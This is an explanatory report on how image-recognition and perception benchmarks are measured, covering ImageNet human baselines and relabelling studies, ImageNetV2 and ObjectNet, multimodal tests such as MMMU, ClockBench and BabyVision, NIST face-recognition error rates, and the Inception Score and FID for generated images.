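| Number of people | One, from an experiment with two |
| Qualifications | Practice on 500 images |
| Recruitment | Apparently a volunteer from the organisers' lab |
| Representative sample | No |
| Incentives | No payment mentioned |
| Same response format | Yes, five guesses from the same 1,000 classes |
| Same examples and tools | No: the person had 13 pictures per class on screen and a search box, while networks trained on about 1.3 million pictures |
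| Time limit | None mentioned |
| Statistics | Error rate and a comparison with GoogLeNet, but no interval for the person |

The original paper describes its small experiment fairly thoroughly and includes most of these details, but other people left them out when they quoted the result. The public version of the labelling page already credits the score to "our best annotators", in the plural. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives about 5% as the error rate of "a trained human".

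The ImageNet account does not mention incentives, but they may matter. In the viewing-time experiment, online workers earned over $10 an hour, and even with 10 seconds per image they scored about 10 points lower than the people in the laboratory. Mayo and colleagues think distraction was the likely cause. A1 had a strong reason to concentrate because he had set out to compete with the machine, so paid strangers with the same training might well have done worse.

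*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks developers to justify a human summary score if it is neither the mean nor the measure they use for the model. The 5.1% is the better of two results. Their average is 8.5%, which GoogLeNet had already beaten in 2014. A representative sample of adults without special practice would probably score closer to AI Impacts' five beginners, and AlexNet passed the median of that group in 2012. Under the stricter scoring used by Shankar and colleagues, even the leading models of 2020 were only about level with the best of the study's human labellers.

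## Whether ImageNet gains hold on corrected labels and new photographs

A rising ImageNet score can mislead in three ways. The labels may be wrong or incomplete, so that a system gains points by reproducing mistakes. Researchers may have tuned their systems to the same 50,000 validation images for so long that the score no longer reflects performance on other images. The systems may have improved only on the kind of photograph that ImageNet contains. Researchers have tested for these problems by relabelling the original photographs, collecting new ones using the original method, and collecting or altering photographs to make them deliberately different from ImageNet's.

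### New labels for the old photographs

In 2020, two teams had annotators compare possible labels, instead of confirming one suggestion at a time as ImageNet's workers had done.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), covers 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. The team combined each image's original label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 candidates per image. Annotators first judged each candidate on its own, as in the original procedure. A second group then saw the most popular candidates together and chose one label for each object and one for the main object.

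More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from several classes. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object other than the one in ImageNet's label. Models' top-1 accuracy was roughly 10 points lower on images with several objects, but the difference almost disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct. Annotators accepted the best models' predictions nearly as often as the original labels, which means that untrained annotators can no longer tell whether a further gain is real.

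Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the whole validation set. They used six models' predictions to suggest labels and kept the original label without review where all six agreed with it. For the other 24,889 images, five people judged up to eight candidate labels side by side. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the remaining 3,163 images because no label passed review, and scored models by multi-label accuracy.

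| Top-1 accuracy (%) | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4 | 62.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 82.9 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Noisy Student | 88.4 | 90.6 |
| The original labels themselves | 100 | 90.0 |

Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both sets of labels. Between ResNet-50 and Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, it rose by 12.3 points on the original labels but only 7.6 on the new ones. When Beyer and colleagues fitted separate lines to the weaker and stronger halves of their models, an extra point on the original labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones in the weaker half and 0.51 in the stronger half. Noisy Student's predictions even matched the new labels slightly better than the original labels did, so the original labels were no longer accurate enough to evaluate it.

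Photographs of desktop computers help to explain the weaker gains. Most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet classes. A system that named one of the correct objects at random would match the original label about 30% of the time. VGG-16 matched it 60% of the time and Noisy Student 71%. The organisers labelled the training images in the same way, so a network can raise its score by learning which of several correct answers is usually chosen as the label, a skill that is useless outside ImageNet.

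### What the best models still got wrong

By 2022, the best models made so few errors that people could check them all by hand. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B, a Google network with 3 billion parameters. The mistakes came from the roughly 20,000 validation images for which Shankar and colleagues had already accepted multiple labels. Five reviewers looked at the predictions that nobody had judged before and debated any disagreements. In one image, the model had labeled a yellow car "taxi", though the car had no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and marked the answer correct.

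Reviewers decided that 298 of the model's 676 apparent mistakes were correct answers, unclear cases, or the result of a bad label, which raised its accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 41% of the remaining 378 were "major" errors, which a person who knew the classes would find obviously wrong. In one, the model called a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Bad labels therefore can't account for all the remaining errors, even at this level of accuracy.

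This review also updates the comparison with people. A 2022 model called Greedy Soups scored 98.6% on the 1,000 original photographs that Shankar's labellers had marked, and the best of the five labellers scored 97.4%, a gap of about 12 photographs. On objects alone, that labeller was slightly ahead, at 99.0% to 98.8%. Vasudevan and colleagues re-examined only images that one of their models had got wrong, so the corrections were more likely to help the models than the labeller.

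*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough relabelling so far. Seven trained annotators worked through the whole validation set in groups of related classes, drew a box around each object and revised the class definitions as they went. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the images have more than one valid label.

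The measured error rate of ImageNet's labels depends on how hard people look and what they count as an error. The ImageNet organisers had found only five wrong labels in 1,500 images. Accounts of a single earlier study also disagree. Vasudevan and colleagues cite it for an error rate of 5.83%, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the study's estimate as about 20%.

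The table shows how the 2026 labels affect current models' accuracy, in percent. The last two columns cover only images with a single valid label.

| | Old labels | New labels | Old label right | Old label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0 | 77.0 | 78.9 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 36.3 |
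| EVA-02 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |

Correcting the labels cuts EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 from 19 points to 14. On images with wrong labels, the models' ranking is almost completely reversed, with the multimodal models doing best. EVA-02 trained on labels with the same sort of errors, so it probably reproduces some of them. However, the annotators could see multimodal models' suggestions during a final check, which may have biased the new labels towards such models' answers. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge both this risk and their annotators' lack of wildlife expertise.

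### New photographs collected in the old way

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, later known as ImageNetV2, to find out whether researchers had fitted their systems to the validation images. They searched Flickr for pictures from about the same period as ImageNet's and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task used to build ImageNet. At least ten workers saw each picture, and its *selection frequency* was the share who said it showed the class. The team then drew ten pictures per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original images.

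All the models did worse. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent.

| | Original | Rebuilt | Drop | Rank on original | Rank on rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90% on 10,000 new images, a drop equal to about five years of progress. Chance could explain a difference of about one percentage point at most.

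Test-set fitting would have left a different pattern. Researchers developed later models after many more rounds of tuning on the same images, so those models should have lost the most, and some of their lead should have disappeared. Instead the order hardly changed, and the few swaps at the top were between models with almost equal scores. Recht and colleagues fitted the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

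with accuracy in percent. Each point gained on the original images was worth slightly more than a point on the new ones.

The "slightly more" depends on the scale used. In log-odds, the better model, PNASNet, lost 0.62, while AlexNet lost 0.50. Most of the gains still hold without a slope above 1. PNASNet's lead over AlexNet is 1.32 in log-odds on the original images and 1.20 on the new ones, so about nine tenths of the progress carried over.

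Overlap between the training and validation images also had little effect on accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues found exact copies of 797 validation images in the training set, each labeled differently in the two sets. When they removed the copies and retrained two networks, top-1 accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points.

The new test set could still have missed two kinds of fitting. First, as Recht and colleagues point out, tuning might have lowered every model's accuracy on the new photographs by about the same amount, without changing their order. Second, the new test set copied ImageNet's labelling procedure, so a network that had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use would have kept much of that advantage. Recht's result can therefore be consistent with the weaker gains that Beyer and colleagues found.

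Whether accuracy fell, and by how much, depended on how the test pictures were chosen. Recht's team also built two easier versions of the test set from the same pool of photographs. When they used only pictures with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, average accuracy was 3.2 points below that on the original test set. With the ten most frequently selected pictures in each class, it was 2.1 points above. As far as the team could tell, all three versions had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. About the same gap separated the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and a few similar ones.

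Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop to noise in the matching. They compared it to sorting coins. Suppose you have a pile of coins that always land heads and a pile of fair coins. You toss each coin ten times and, from the fair pile, keep only those that land heads every time. The two groups now have identical records, but the fair coins will still land tails half the time on later tosses. Similarly, some of the new photographs matched ImageNet's only because a few workers were generous in judging them.

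The team measured again with 40 workers per image. Average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

Wrong labels may also account for some of the drop. Volkov and colleagues estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 new labels are wrong, based on images where two very different models agree with each other but not with the label. The estimate assumes that the models are equally reliable on both sets, which is doubtful when the new photographs are harder. Vasudevan's reviewers checked 100 of ViT-3B's apparent errors on the new set by hand and found that 47 were not clear errors, close to the 44% on the original set. Better labels would therefore remove a similar share of the errors from both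 sets, and the new set would still be harder for models, though it was hardly any harder for the five trained people in Shankar's study.

### Photographs that differ on purpose

ImageNet photographs often show one object in a typical setting. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) collected photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so that a system couldn't use a kitchen background to recognise a kettle, for example. Accuracy on ObjectNet was 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. Its licence forbids tuning models on the dataset, which gives it some protection against test-set fitting (*Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, 2022).

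Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the original test had run the models on whole scenes with several objects. Isolating the object recovered about 10–15% of the loss, but Borji agreed that the models still did dramatically worse. The loss is much larger than the one on Recht's photographs. The viewing-time experiment by Mayo and colleagues showed that ObjectNet's pictures are not unusually hard for people.

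Other researchers alter the validation images, for instance by adding random noise, rotating them by a fixed amount or adding artificial snow. Recht and colleagues report that standard models do significantly worse on these images too. Such tests show which change lowers accuracy, although some of the changes, such as falling snow, are rare in ImageNet.

*Adversarial examples* are images that someone has altered to make a system fail. An attacker with access to a network can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would push the network towards a wrong answer. Changing every pixel by a tiny amount in the harmful direction can change the network's label while the picture looks the same to a person. The changes must be finely tuned, because networks cope much better with random ones. A high benchmark score offers little reassurance about these attacks, because it averages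 over photographs that nobody picked to defeat the network, while an attacker looks for the worst case. Resistance to these attacks doesn't necessarily help with ordinary variation either. Recht's team tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist them, and it lost about as much accuracy on their rebuilt version of the test as its accuracy on the original would predict.

### Whether people and machines miss the same images

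Two systems can have equal scores but fail on completely different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues compared the errors of people and convolutional networks on a version of ImageNet with 16 broad classes. According to Vasudevan and colleagues' summary, the networks made remarkably similar mistakes to one another, but their mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

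*Cohen's kappa* is a standard way to measure overlap beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A1, the annotator behind the 5.1% human error rate, and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong on 92.1% of their 1,500 images. Two unrelated observers with the same error rates would agree in this sense on an expected 88.8%, so κ is 0.30. For A1 and the second annotator, κ is 0.23 on the 204 images they shared.

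On these figures, the two people's mistakes were no more alike than those of A1 and the machine. But the value for the two people rests on only five images that both missed, and a wrong label counts as a shared mistake, which inflates both values. The comparison by Geirhos and colleagues is better evidence because its sixteen broad classes make bad labels and confusion over obscure dog breeds much less likely, though it predates the large models trained on images and text.

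### Newer models on unusual images

The 2026 relabelling allows some of these comparisons with recent models, because the annotators also marked toys, drawings and other stylised versions of objects. EfficientNetV2, a conventional network trained on labelled images, scored 9.8 points lower on these 410 pictures than on single-label images in general. EVA-02 lost 4.2 points and GPT-5.4 lost 2.3, though with so few pictures GPT-5.4's drop could be chance. Despite its smaller drop, GPT-5.4's accuracy of 75.6% was still well below EVA-02's 87.3%.

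Cropping changes the comparison more. On whole photographs, EVA-02 scored 91.4% and Gemma 4, a multimodal model from Google, scored 75.4%. When Volkov and colleagues cut out every object they had marked and tested the models on each one, EVA-02 fell to 58.0% and Gemma 4 to 59.7%. Many of these crops were small and showed almost nothing around the object. With wider crops that still contained only one marked object, EVA-02 led again, 77.8% to 65.8%.

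The trend therefore holds up much better on some of these tests than on others. Almost all of the improvement from AlexNet to the best networks of 2018 also appears on Recht's new photographs. Among the strongest models of 2020, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponds to only about half a point on corrected labels. The accuracy level carries over worst, as ObjectNet shows, so a model's ImageNet score is a poor guide to its accuracy on photographs from elsewhere. Even the ranking of models, which hardly changed in 2019, is less dependable now that the models being compared are trained on such different data.

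## Newer perception tests: questions about images, and face recognition

ImageNet tests only whether a model can name the object in a photograph. Multimodal models can respond to almost any question about an image, so researchers have tested them on everything from university exams to puzzles for small children. By January 2026, the best reported score on one set of exam questions was higher than the score of students who had tried them. That month, the best model on a set of children's puzzles scored about half as high as adults.

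### Four tests and their human baselines

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects. Most are multiple choice. One shows a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium and asks for the five stages in order. For the human baseline, 90 final-year students, three per subject, each answered 30 questions in their own field and could consult their textbooks. The paper gives a worst score of 76.2%, a middle score of 82.6% and a best score of 88.6%.

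*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) presents BlindTest, a test designed to require almost no knowledge. Its seven tasks use simple shapes and letters. One task is to name the letter circled in red in a word, and another is to count how often two lines cross. The researchers expected people to score 100% and reported that as the human score without measuring it.

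On ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model has to decide whether an analogue clock shows a possible time and, if so, read the time. For other questions, it has to add some minutes, turn one of the hands by a given angle, or convert the time to another time zone. The leaderboard includes a human score but no details about the people tested.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) bases its 388 puzzles on textbooks for children under 12 and on tests of visual development. In one puzzle, tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to say which item leads to which bin. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test. Twenty children from each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) took a 20-question version in a 45-minute lesson.

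| Test | People | Best model at launch | Latest score found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (2023) | 76.2–88.6% | 59% (Gemini Ultra) | 92.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| BlindTest (2024) | 100% (assumed) | 77.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | – |
| ClockBench (2025) | 89.1–90.7% | 13.3% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 50.6% (GPT-5.4) |
| BabyVision (2026) | 94.1% | 49.7% (Gemini 3 Pro) | – |

Models caught up with students on MMMU in a little over two years. Chen and colleagues cite a score of 92.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, about four points above the best student's.

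People's lead over AI models on ClockBench has roughly halved. It was 76 points at launch, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, and about 40 points by April 2026, according to *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026), a news item that cites the AI Index. Not all of the change comes from better models, because the same models scored higher on the later leaderboard than at launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 13.3% to 18.9%, and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting went from 8.4% to 11.1%, so the questions or the scoring may have changed in between.

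BabyVision's comparison with children also needs some caution. Chen and colleagues report that most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and that the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, was about 20 points behind six-year-olds. On a test of 20 questions, that is a gap of four answers, and all the children came from a single school population. The result for adults is much firmer. They beat Gemini 3 Pro on all 22 types of puzzle. The widest gap was on counting stacked blocks when some are hidden, where adults scored 100% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 20.5%.

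### Guessing from the text

A model can get an exam question right without using the picture. One MMMU question shows a cartoon and asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation. A text-only model chose "Western farmers" from its general knowledge. Another text-only model stated that it couldn't see the image but still got the virus question right, because only one of the four options listed the stages in their usual order.

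Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU without any images. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues use the same figure as the share of questions that don't need the image, but that is too high, because random guessing already gets about 22%. If the model knew the answers to a share k of the questions and guessed the rest blindly, then

k + 0.22 × (1 − k) = 0.429

and k is about 0.27. So the text alone probably gave away about a quarter of the answers, which is still a lot for a test of vision.

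Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these shortcuts in *MMMU-Pro*. They had four text-only models answer every question ten times each, and dropped any question that at least three of the models got right more than half the time. They then raised the number of answer options from four to ten. Finally, they made a second version of each question as a screenshot or photograph, so that a model has to read the question from the image too.

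| GPT-4o | Score |
|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 69.1% |
| Filtered questions, four options | 64.7% |
| Filtered questions, ten options | 54.0% |
| Ten options, question inside the image | 49.7% |

GPT-4o's score fell the most with the extra options, by 10.7 points. Fewer lucky guesses explain only part of this drop. If GPT-4o could answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, the equation above puts the share it could answer at 53%, and it should then have scored about 59% with ten options. The other five points suggest that it had often been ruling out weak options, or that the new wrong answers were more plausible than the old ones.

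The human scores for the harder test, from 73.0% to 85.4%, are estimates because no one took the new version. The researchers reused the original students' answers, picked an option at random where a student had left no written working, and assumed that people would do equally well with screenshots. A model scoring above these figures therefore hasn't been shown to outperform people on the new test.

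### Why a model can read a diagram but not a clock

Even when a question can't be answered without its image, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly about it. For MMMU, researchers sorted 150 of GPT-4V's mistakes by hand and attributed 35% to perception, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. On MMMU-Pro, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score by 14.5 points in technology and engineering but only 1.6 points in art and design. Some of the progress on exam questions could therefore come from better reasoning, without any improvement in perception.

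BlindTest separates errors in seeing the image from errors in understanding the question or counting by changing the picture while keeping the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 66% of the time, and its score rose to 100% when the researchers moved the circles apart. Since the model could answer the same question about separate circles, the overlap must have caused the errors.

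Prior knowledge can make models count less accurately. All four leading models were at least 83% accurate with five overlapping circles, but with six, three of them dropped to nearly zero. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a picture with more than five circles, it answered "five" 99.7% of the time. The researchers think the models had learned the Olympic logo and answered based on it rather than the image.

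They also looked for where the information gets lost. A multimodal model usually has a vision *encoder*, which turns the image into numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write an answer. The team took the encoders of two small open models and trained a simple classifier on their output. It detected whether two circles overlapped, and counted how often two lines crossed, with at least 99.47% accuracy. The encoders had therefore kept the necessary detail, and the language models had failed to use it. This is good evidence for those two models, though training on the task gave the classifier an advantage, and commercial models may fail for other reasons.

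This helps to explain the contrast between diagrams and clocks. A model can answer a question about a labelled diagram using several aids, including the labels, the answer options and background knowledge of the subject. The time on a clock depends entirely on the angles of the hands, so a model can't work it out from general knowledge about clocks. It also has to do some arithmetic. The University of Edinburgh's *Most AI struggles to read clocks and calendars* describes the task as a combination of spatial awareness, context and basic maths.

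IEEE Spectrum suggests that models may misread clocks because they confuse the two hands or misjudge their angles. The minute hand moves 6 degrees a minute, so misjudging it by 6 degrees causes an error of only one minute. Someone who mixes up the hands at 2:15 will read about 3:11, which is almost an hour out. The Decoder gives a median error of 3 minutes for people and an hour for the best model. Slightly misjudging the minute hand can't produce an error that large, so models probably often confused the hands or got the hour wrong.

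If models fail because they don't take in the detail, extra reasoning shouldn't help much, and the results mostly fit this. On BlindTest, a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 71.6%, against 72.8% for the ordinary one. On ClockBench, the reasoning versions did much worse. Qwen3-VL scored 14.4% with reasoning and 39.4% without, and GPT-5 Pro scored 11.1%, against 32.8% for GPT-5 Chat. But reasoning raised Qwen3-VL's score on BabyVision slightly, from 19.5% to 22.2%. Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page reports that on spatial puzzles, step-by-step reasoning helps most closed models but lowers the scores of many open ones.

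Chen and colleagues think models do poorly on these puzzles because they turn shapes and lines into descriptions and lose detail, while people match a shape or follow a line directly. In the puzzle with the bins, Gemini 3 Pro described the path of each line in words, switched lines at a crossing and swapped the cup with the apple core. If words were the main obstacle, models that can draw their answers should do better. The researchers tested three image generators on 280 of the puzzles. The best, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none of the three solved any of the mazes. The comparison is rough because the models and scoring differed, but it gives the explanation little support.

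### Whether the remaining gaps still exist

The BlindTest and BabyVision scores come from models that developers have since replaced. Researchers were still using BlindTest's tasks in March 2026, for example in *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), but that doesn't show how the newest models would perform on them.

Tests of other kinds of precise reading suggest that they would do considerably better. In late 2026, Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page included results for Chartography, the company's own test on specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 45.0%, GPT-6 Astra 71.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 71.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports an even larger jump in transcribing printed string quartets, from 0.19 out of 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.84 for Astra. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find small items on a computer screen, the score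 rose from 76.9% to 92.7%.

A note's pitch depends on its position on the stave, much as the time depends on the position of a clock's hands, so a model that improved this much at reading one probably improved at least somewhat at reading the other. But neither company gives a human score for these tasks, and OpenAI's tables for Astra leave out all four tests above. The gap on clocks was real in April 2026, but it may have been much smaller by late 2026.

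### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition is a much narrower task, but a public body, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested it more consistently. In its continuing tests, NIST runs developers' software on its own photographs, so developers can't keep adjusting a system against known answers, as they can with ImageNet's validation images.

A face recognition system gives each pair of photographs a similarity score. *One-to-one* verification checks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. *One-to-many* identification compares one photograph with a whole gallery. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka ran the one-to-many test in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) mainly on 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, but also used three smaller sets of less controlled pictures.

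Top-1 accuracy would be a poor measure here because a system can either miss a true match or match two different people. The operator chooses a threshold, and pairs with a similarity score above it count as matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. A developer could get a miss rate of zero by declaring every pair a match, so NIST reports the rate of missed matches at a fixed rate of false matches.

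In a search, both rates depend on the threshold and the size of the gallery. NIST distinguishes two kinds of search. In *identification*, the system returns only candidates that score above the threshold. In *investigation*, the threshold is zero, so the system always returns its closest candidates for a person to judge. The miss rate then also depends on how many candidates that person looks at.

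### What the error rates mean in a large search

Even a system well below the top of NIST's one-to-one face recognition ranking looks extremely accurate. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the system ranked 112th of more than 350 on a set of border photographs missed 1.08% of true matches when the threshold was set to allow one false match per million comparisons.

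Suppose someone uses the same threshold to search a gallery. If f is the false-match rate for one comparison, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a search for a person who isn't in a gallery of N people returns at least one false match is

1 − (1 − f)^N

| People in the gallery | Expected false matches per search | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (one flight) | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
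| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 12.3 million | 12.3 | over 99.99% |

Suppose the police run 1,000 searches against the gallery of a million, and 100 of the people they are looking for are in it. The system will miss about one of those 100. Of the other 900 searches, about 570 will match someone who has nothing to do with the case. Cutting these false matches to about one search in 1,000 would require a false-match rate of one in a billion, and the stricter threshold would cause more misses. Real comparisons aren't independent, since relatives look alike, so it makes sense to measure the false-match rate of searches directly, as NIST does.

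The right balance depends on the use. In a 2021 report on airports, NIST contrasts searches for people who should be in the gallery, such as passengers boarding a plane, with searches for people who should not be, such as visitors to a casino that checks for compulsive gamblers. With a gallery of 300 passengers, false matches are rare, and a miss may only mean that staff have to check a passport. At the casino, almost no visitors are in the gallery, so even a low false-match rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

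### Progress and differences between groups

These scores were still improving long after the first systems became useful. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* says that match rates improved overall in NIST's July 2024 reports, and that mostly the same developers remained at the top. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% in that month's one-to-many test for a system from NEC, a Japanese technology company. That figure isn't comparable to the 1.08% above, which comes from one-to-one comparisons of different photographs.

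In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its system achieved top performance in NIST's latest one-to-many test. The company says the system made over 40% fewer errors on border photographs than the one it submitted in 2025. As with ImageNet, the choice of scale affects how large such a gain looks. If the miss rate started at 0.15%, a 40% cut would prevent six misses in 10,000 searches. That would matter to an agency that runs millions of searches, but it hardly changes what the technology can do.

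An average rate can also hide differences between demographic groups. Suppose a threshold gives false matches in 0.1% of searches for most people but in 1% for one group. People in that group would face ten times the risk of a false accusation. If they made up a twentieth of all searches, the overall rate would still be below 0.15%. A buyer therefore needs the false-match rate for each group at the threshold the system will use. IDEMIA says it is in the top tier for fairness on false matches, but a high rank among suppliers doesn't mean the rates are equal across groups.

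The one-to-many results have no natural human baseline, because nobody can search 12 million portraits by eye. People can be compared with machines on single pairs of photographs. They do the same task in an investigation when they review the candidates that the system returns, so the final error rate depends on how well they judge faces that the software has selected for looking alike.

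## Statistical scores for generated images

Generated images can't be checked against a single correct answer, because many different pictures would satisfy a request for a dog. Grading each picture for realism would miss failures that only show up across a whole set. For example, a generator might produce the same flawless dog repeatedly, or copy dogs from its training photographs. Researchers therefore score a large batch at once, usually 50,000 images, and use a recognition network to turn each image into numbers they can compare.

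### The Inception Score

Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score in 2016. It relies on Inception, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each generated image x, the network gives a probability p(y|x) for every class y. The average of these probabilities over all n images is p(y), the mix of classes in the whole batch. The score is

IS = exp[(1/n) Σᵢ KL(p(y|xᵢ) ‖ p(y))]

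where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

If the network gives every image the same probabilities, the score is 1. If it assigns each image to a single class with probability 1 and the images divide evenly among ten classes, each KL term is ln 10 and the score is 10. The score reaches its maximum of 1,000 when such images divide evenly among all 1,000 classes.

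The score therefore rewards recognisable objects and variety between classes, but it ignores variety within a class. A generator that produced one perfect picture per class, repeated 50 times, would get the top score. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that the score also depends on the chosen classifier and never compares the generated images with real ones. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured only 232 for ImageNet's validation photographs, while many of the generators they tested scored around 300.

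### How FID works

The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, does compare generated images with real ones. Researchers calculate it in three steps:

1. They run the generated images and a set of real images through the Inception network. For ImageNet, the real images are usually the training set. Instead of the class probabilities, they record 2,048 numbers, called *features*, from a layer near the end of the network.
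2. For each set, they calculate the average of every feature and the covariance of every pair, which shows how the two vary together. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian, or bell curve, in 2,048 dimensions.
3. They compute the distance between the two Gaussians.

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Here μᵣ and Σᵣ are the averages and covariance matrix for the real images, μ₉ and Σ₉ are those for the generated images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets are closer.

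With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads (standard deviations). Suppose the averages are one unit apart and the spreads are 2 and 1.5. The first term is 1. The variances are 4 and 2.25, so the second term is 4 + 2.25 − 2√(4 × 2.25) = 0.25, and the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. This is also the smallest average squared distance that points would have to move to turn one bell curve into the other.

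The second term penalises a lack of variety. If the averages matched exactly in this example, the generator would still score 0.25 because its images vary too little.

### The trend since the early GANs

CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) measured the FID of several image generators on it. The scores were 26.3 for WGAN-GP (2017), a GAN design, 3.9 for BigGAN-Deep (2019), 2.6 for StyleGAN2-ADA (2020), and 1.8 for PFGM++ (2023), a relative of diffusion models. The early figures are rough, since the published score for the same version of WGAN-GP was 54.0.

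The table shows scores for ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The figures up to 2023 are published scores that Stein and colleagues collected. Yang and colleagues measured MAR-H, BAR-L, iMF and the real photographs. The other two scores come from Xu and Wang's comparison in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (2026). An *autoregressive* generator builds an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the earlier ones.

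| Year | Images | Type of generator | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BigGAN | GAN | 6.95 |
| 2021 | ADM | Diffusion | 3.94 |
| 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.26 |
| 2023 | DiT | Diffusion | 2.27 |
| 2024 | MAR-H | Autoregressive | 1.56 |
| 2025 | SFD | Diffusion | 1.04 |
| 2026 | BAR-L | Autoregressive | 1.01 |
| 2026 | GenFirst | Diffusion family | 0.97 |
| 2026 | iMF with FID training | One-step | 0.76 |
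| – | Held-out photographs | None (real) | 1.68 |

Gaps of a few hundredths mean little. When Yang and colleagues remeasured two other recent generators, they got 1.16 and 1.17, while the published scores were 1.13 and 1.12. Such differences are much too small to explain the overall fall in scores.

### Scoring better than real photographs

The held-out photographs in the table are ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They score 1.68 against the training set, and generated images have scored better than these real photographs since 2024.

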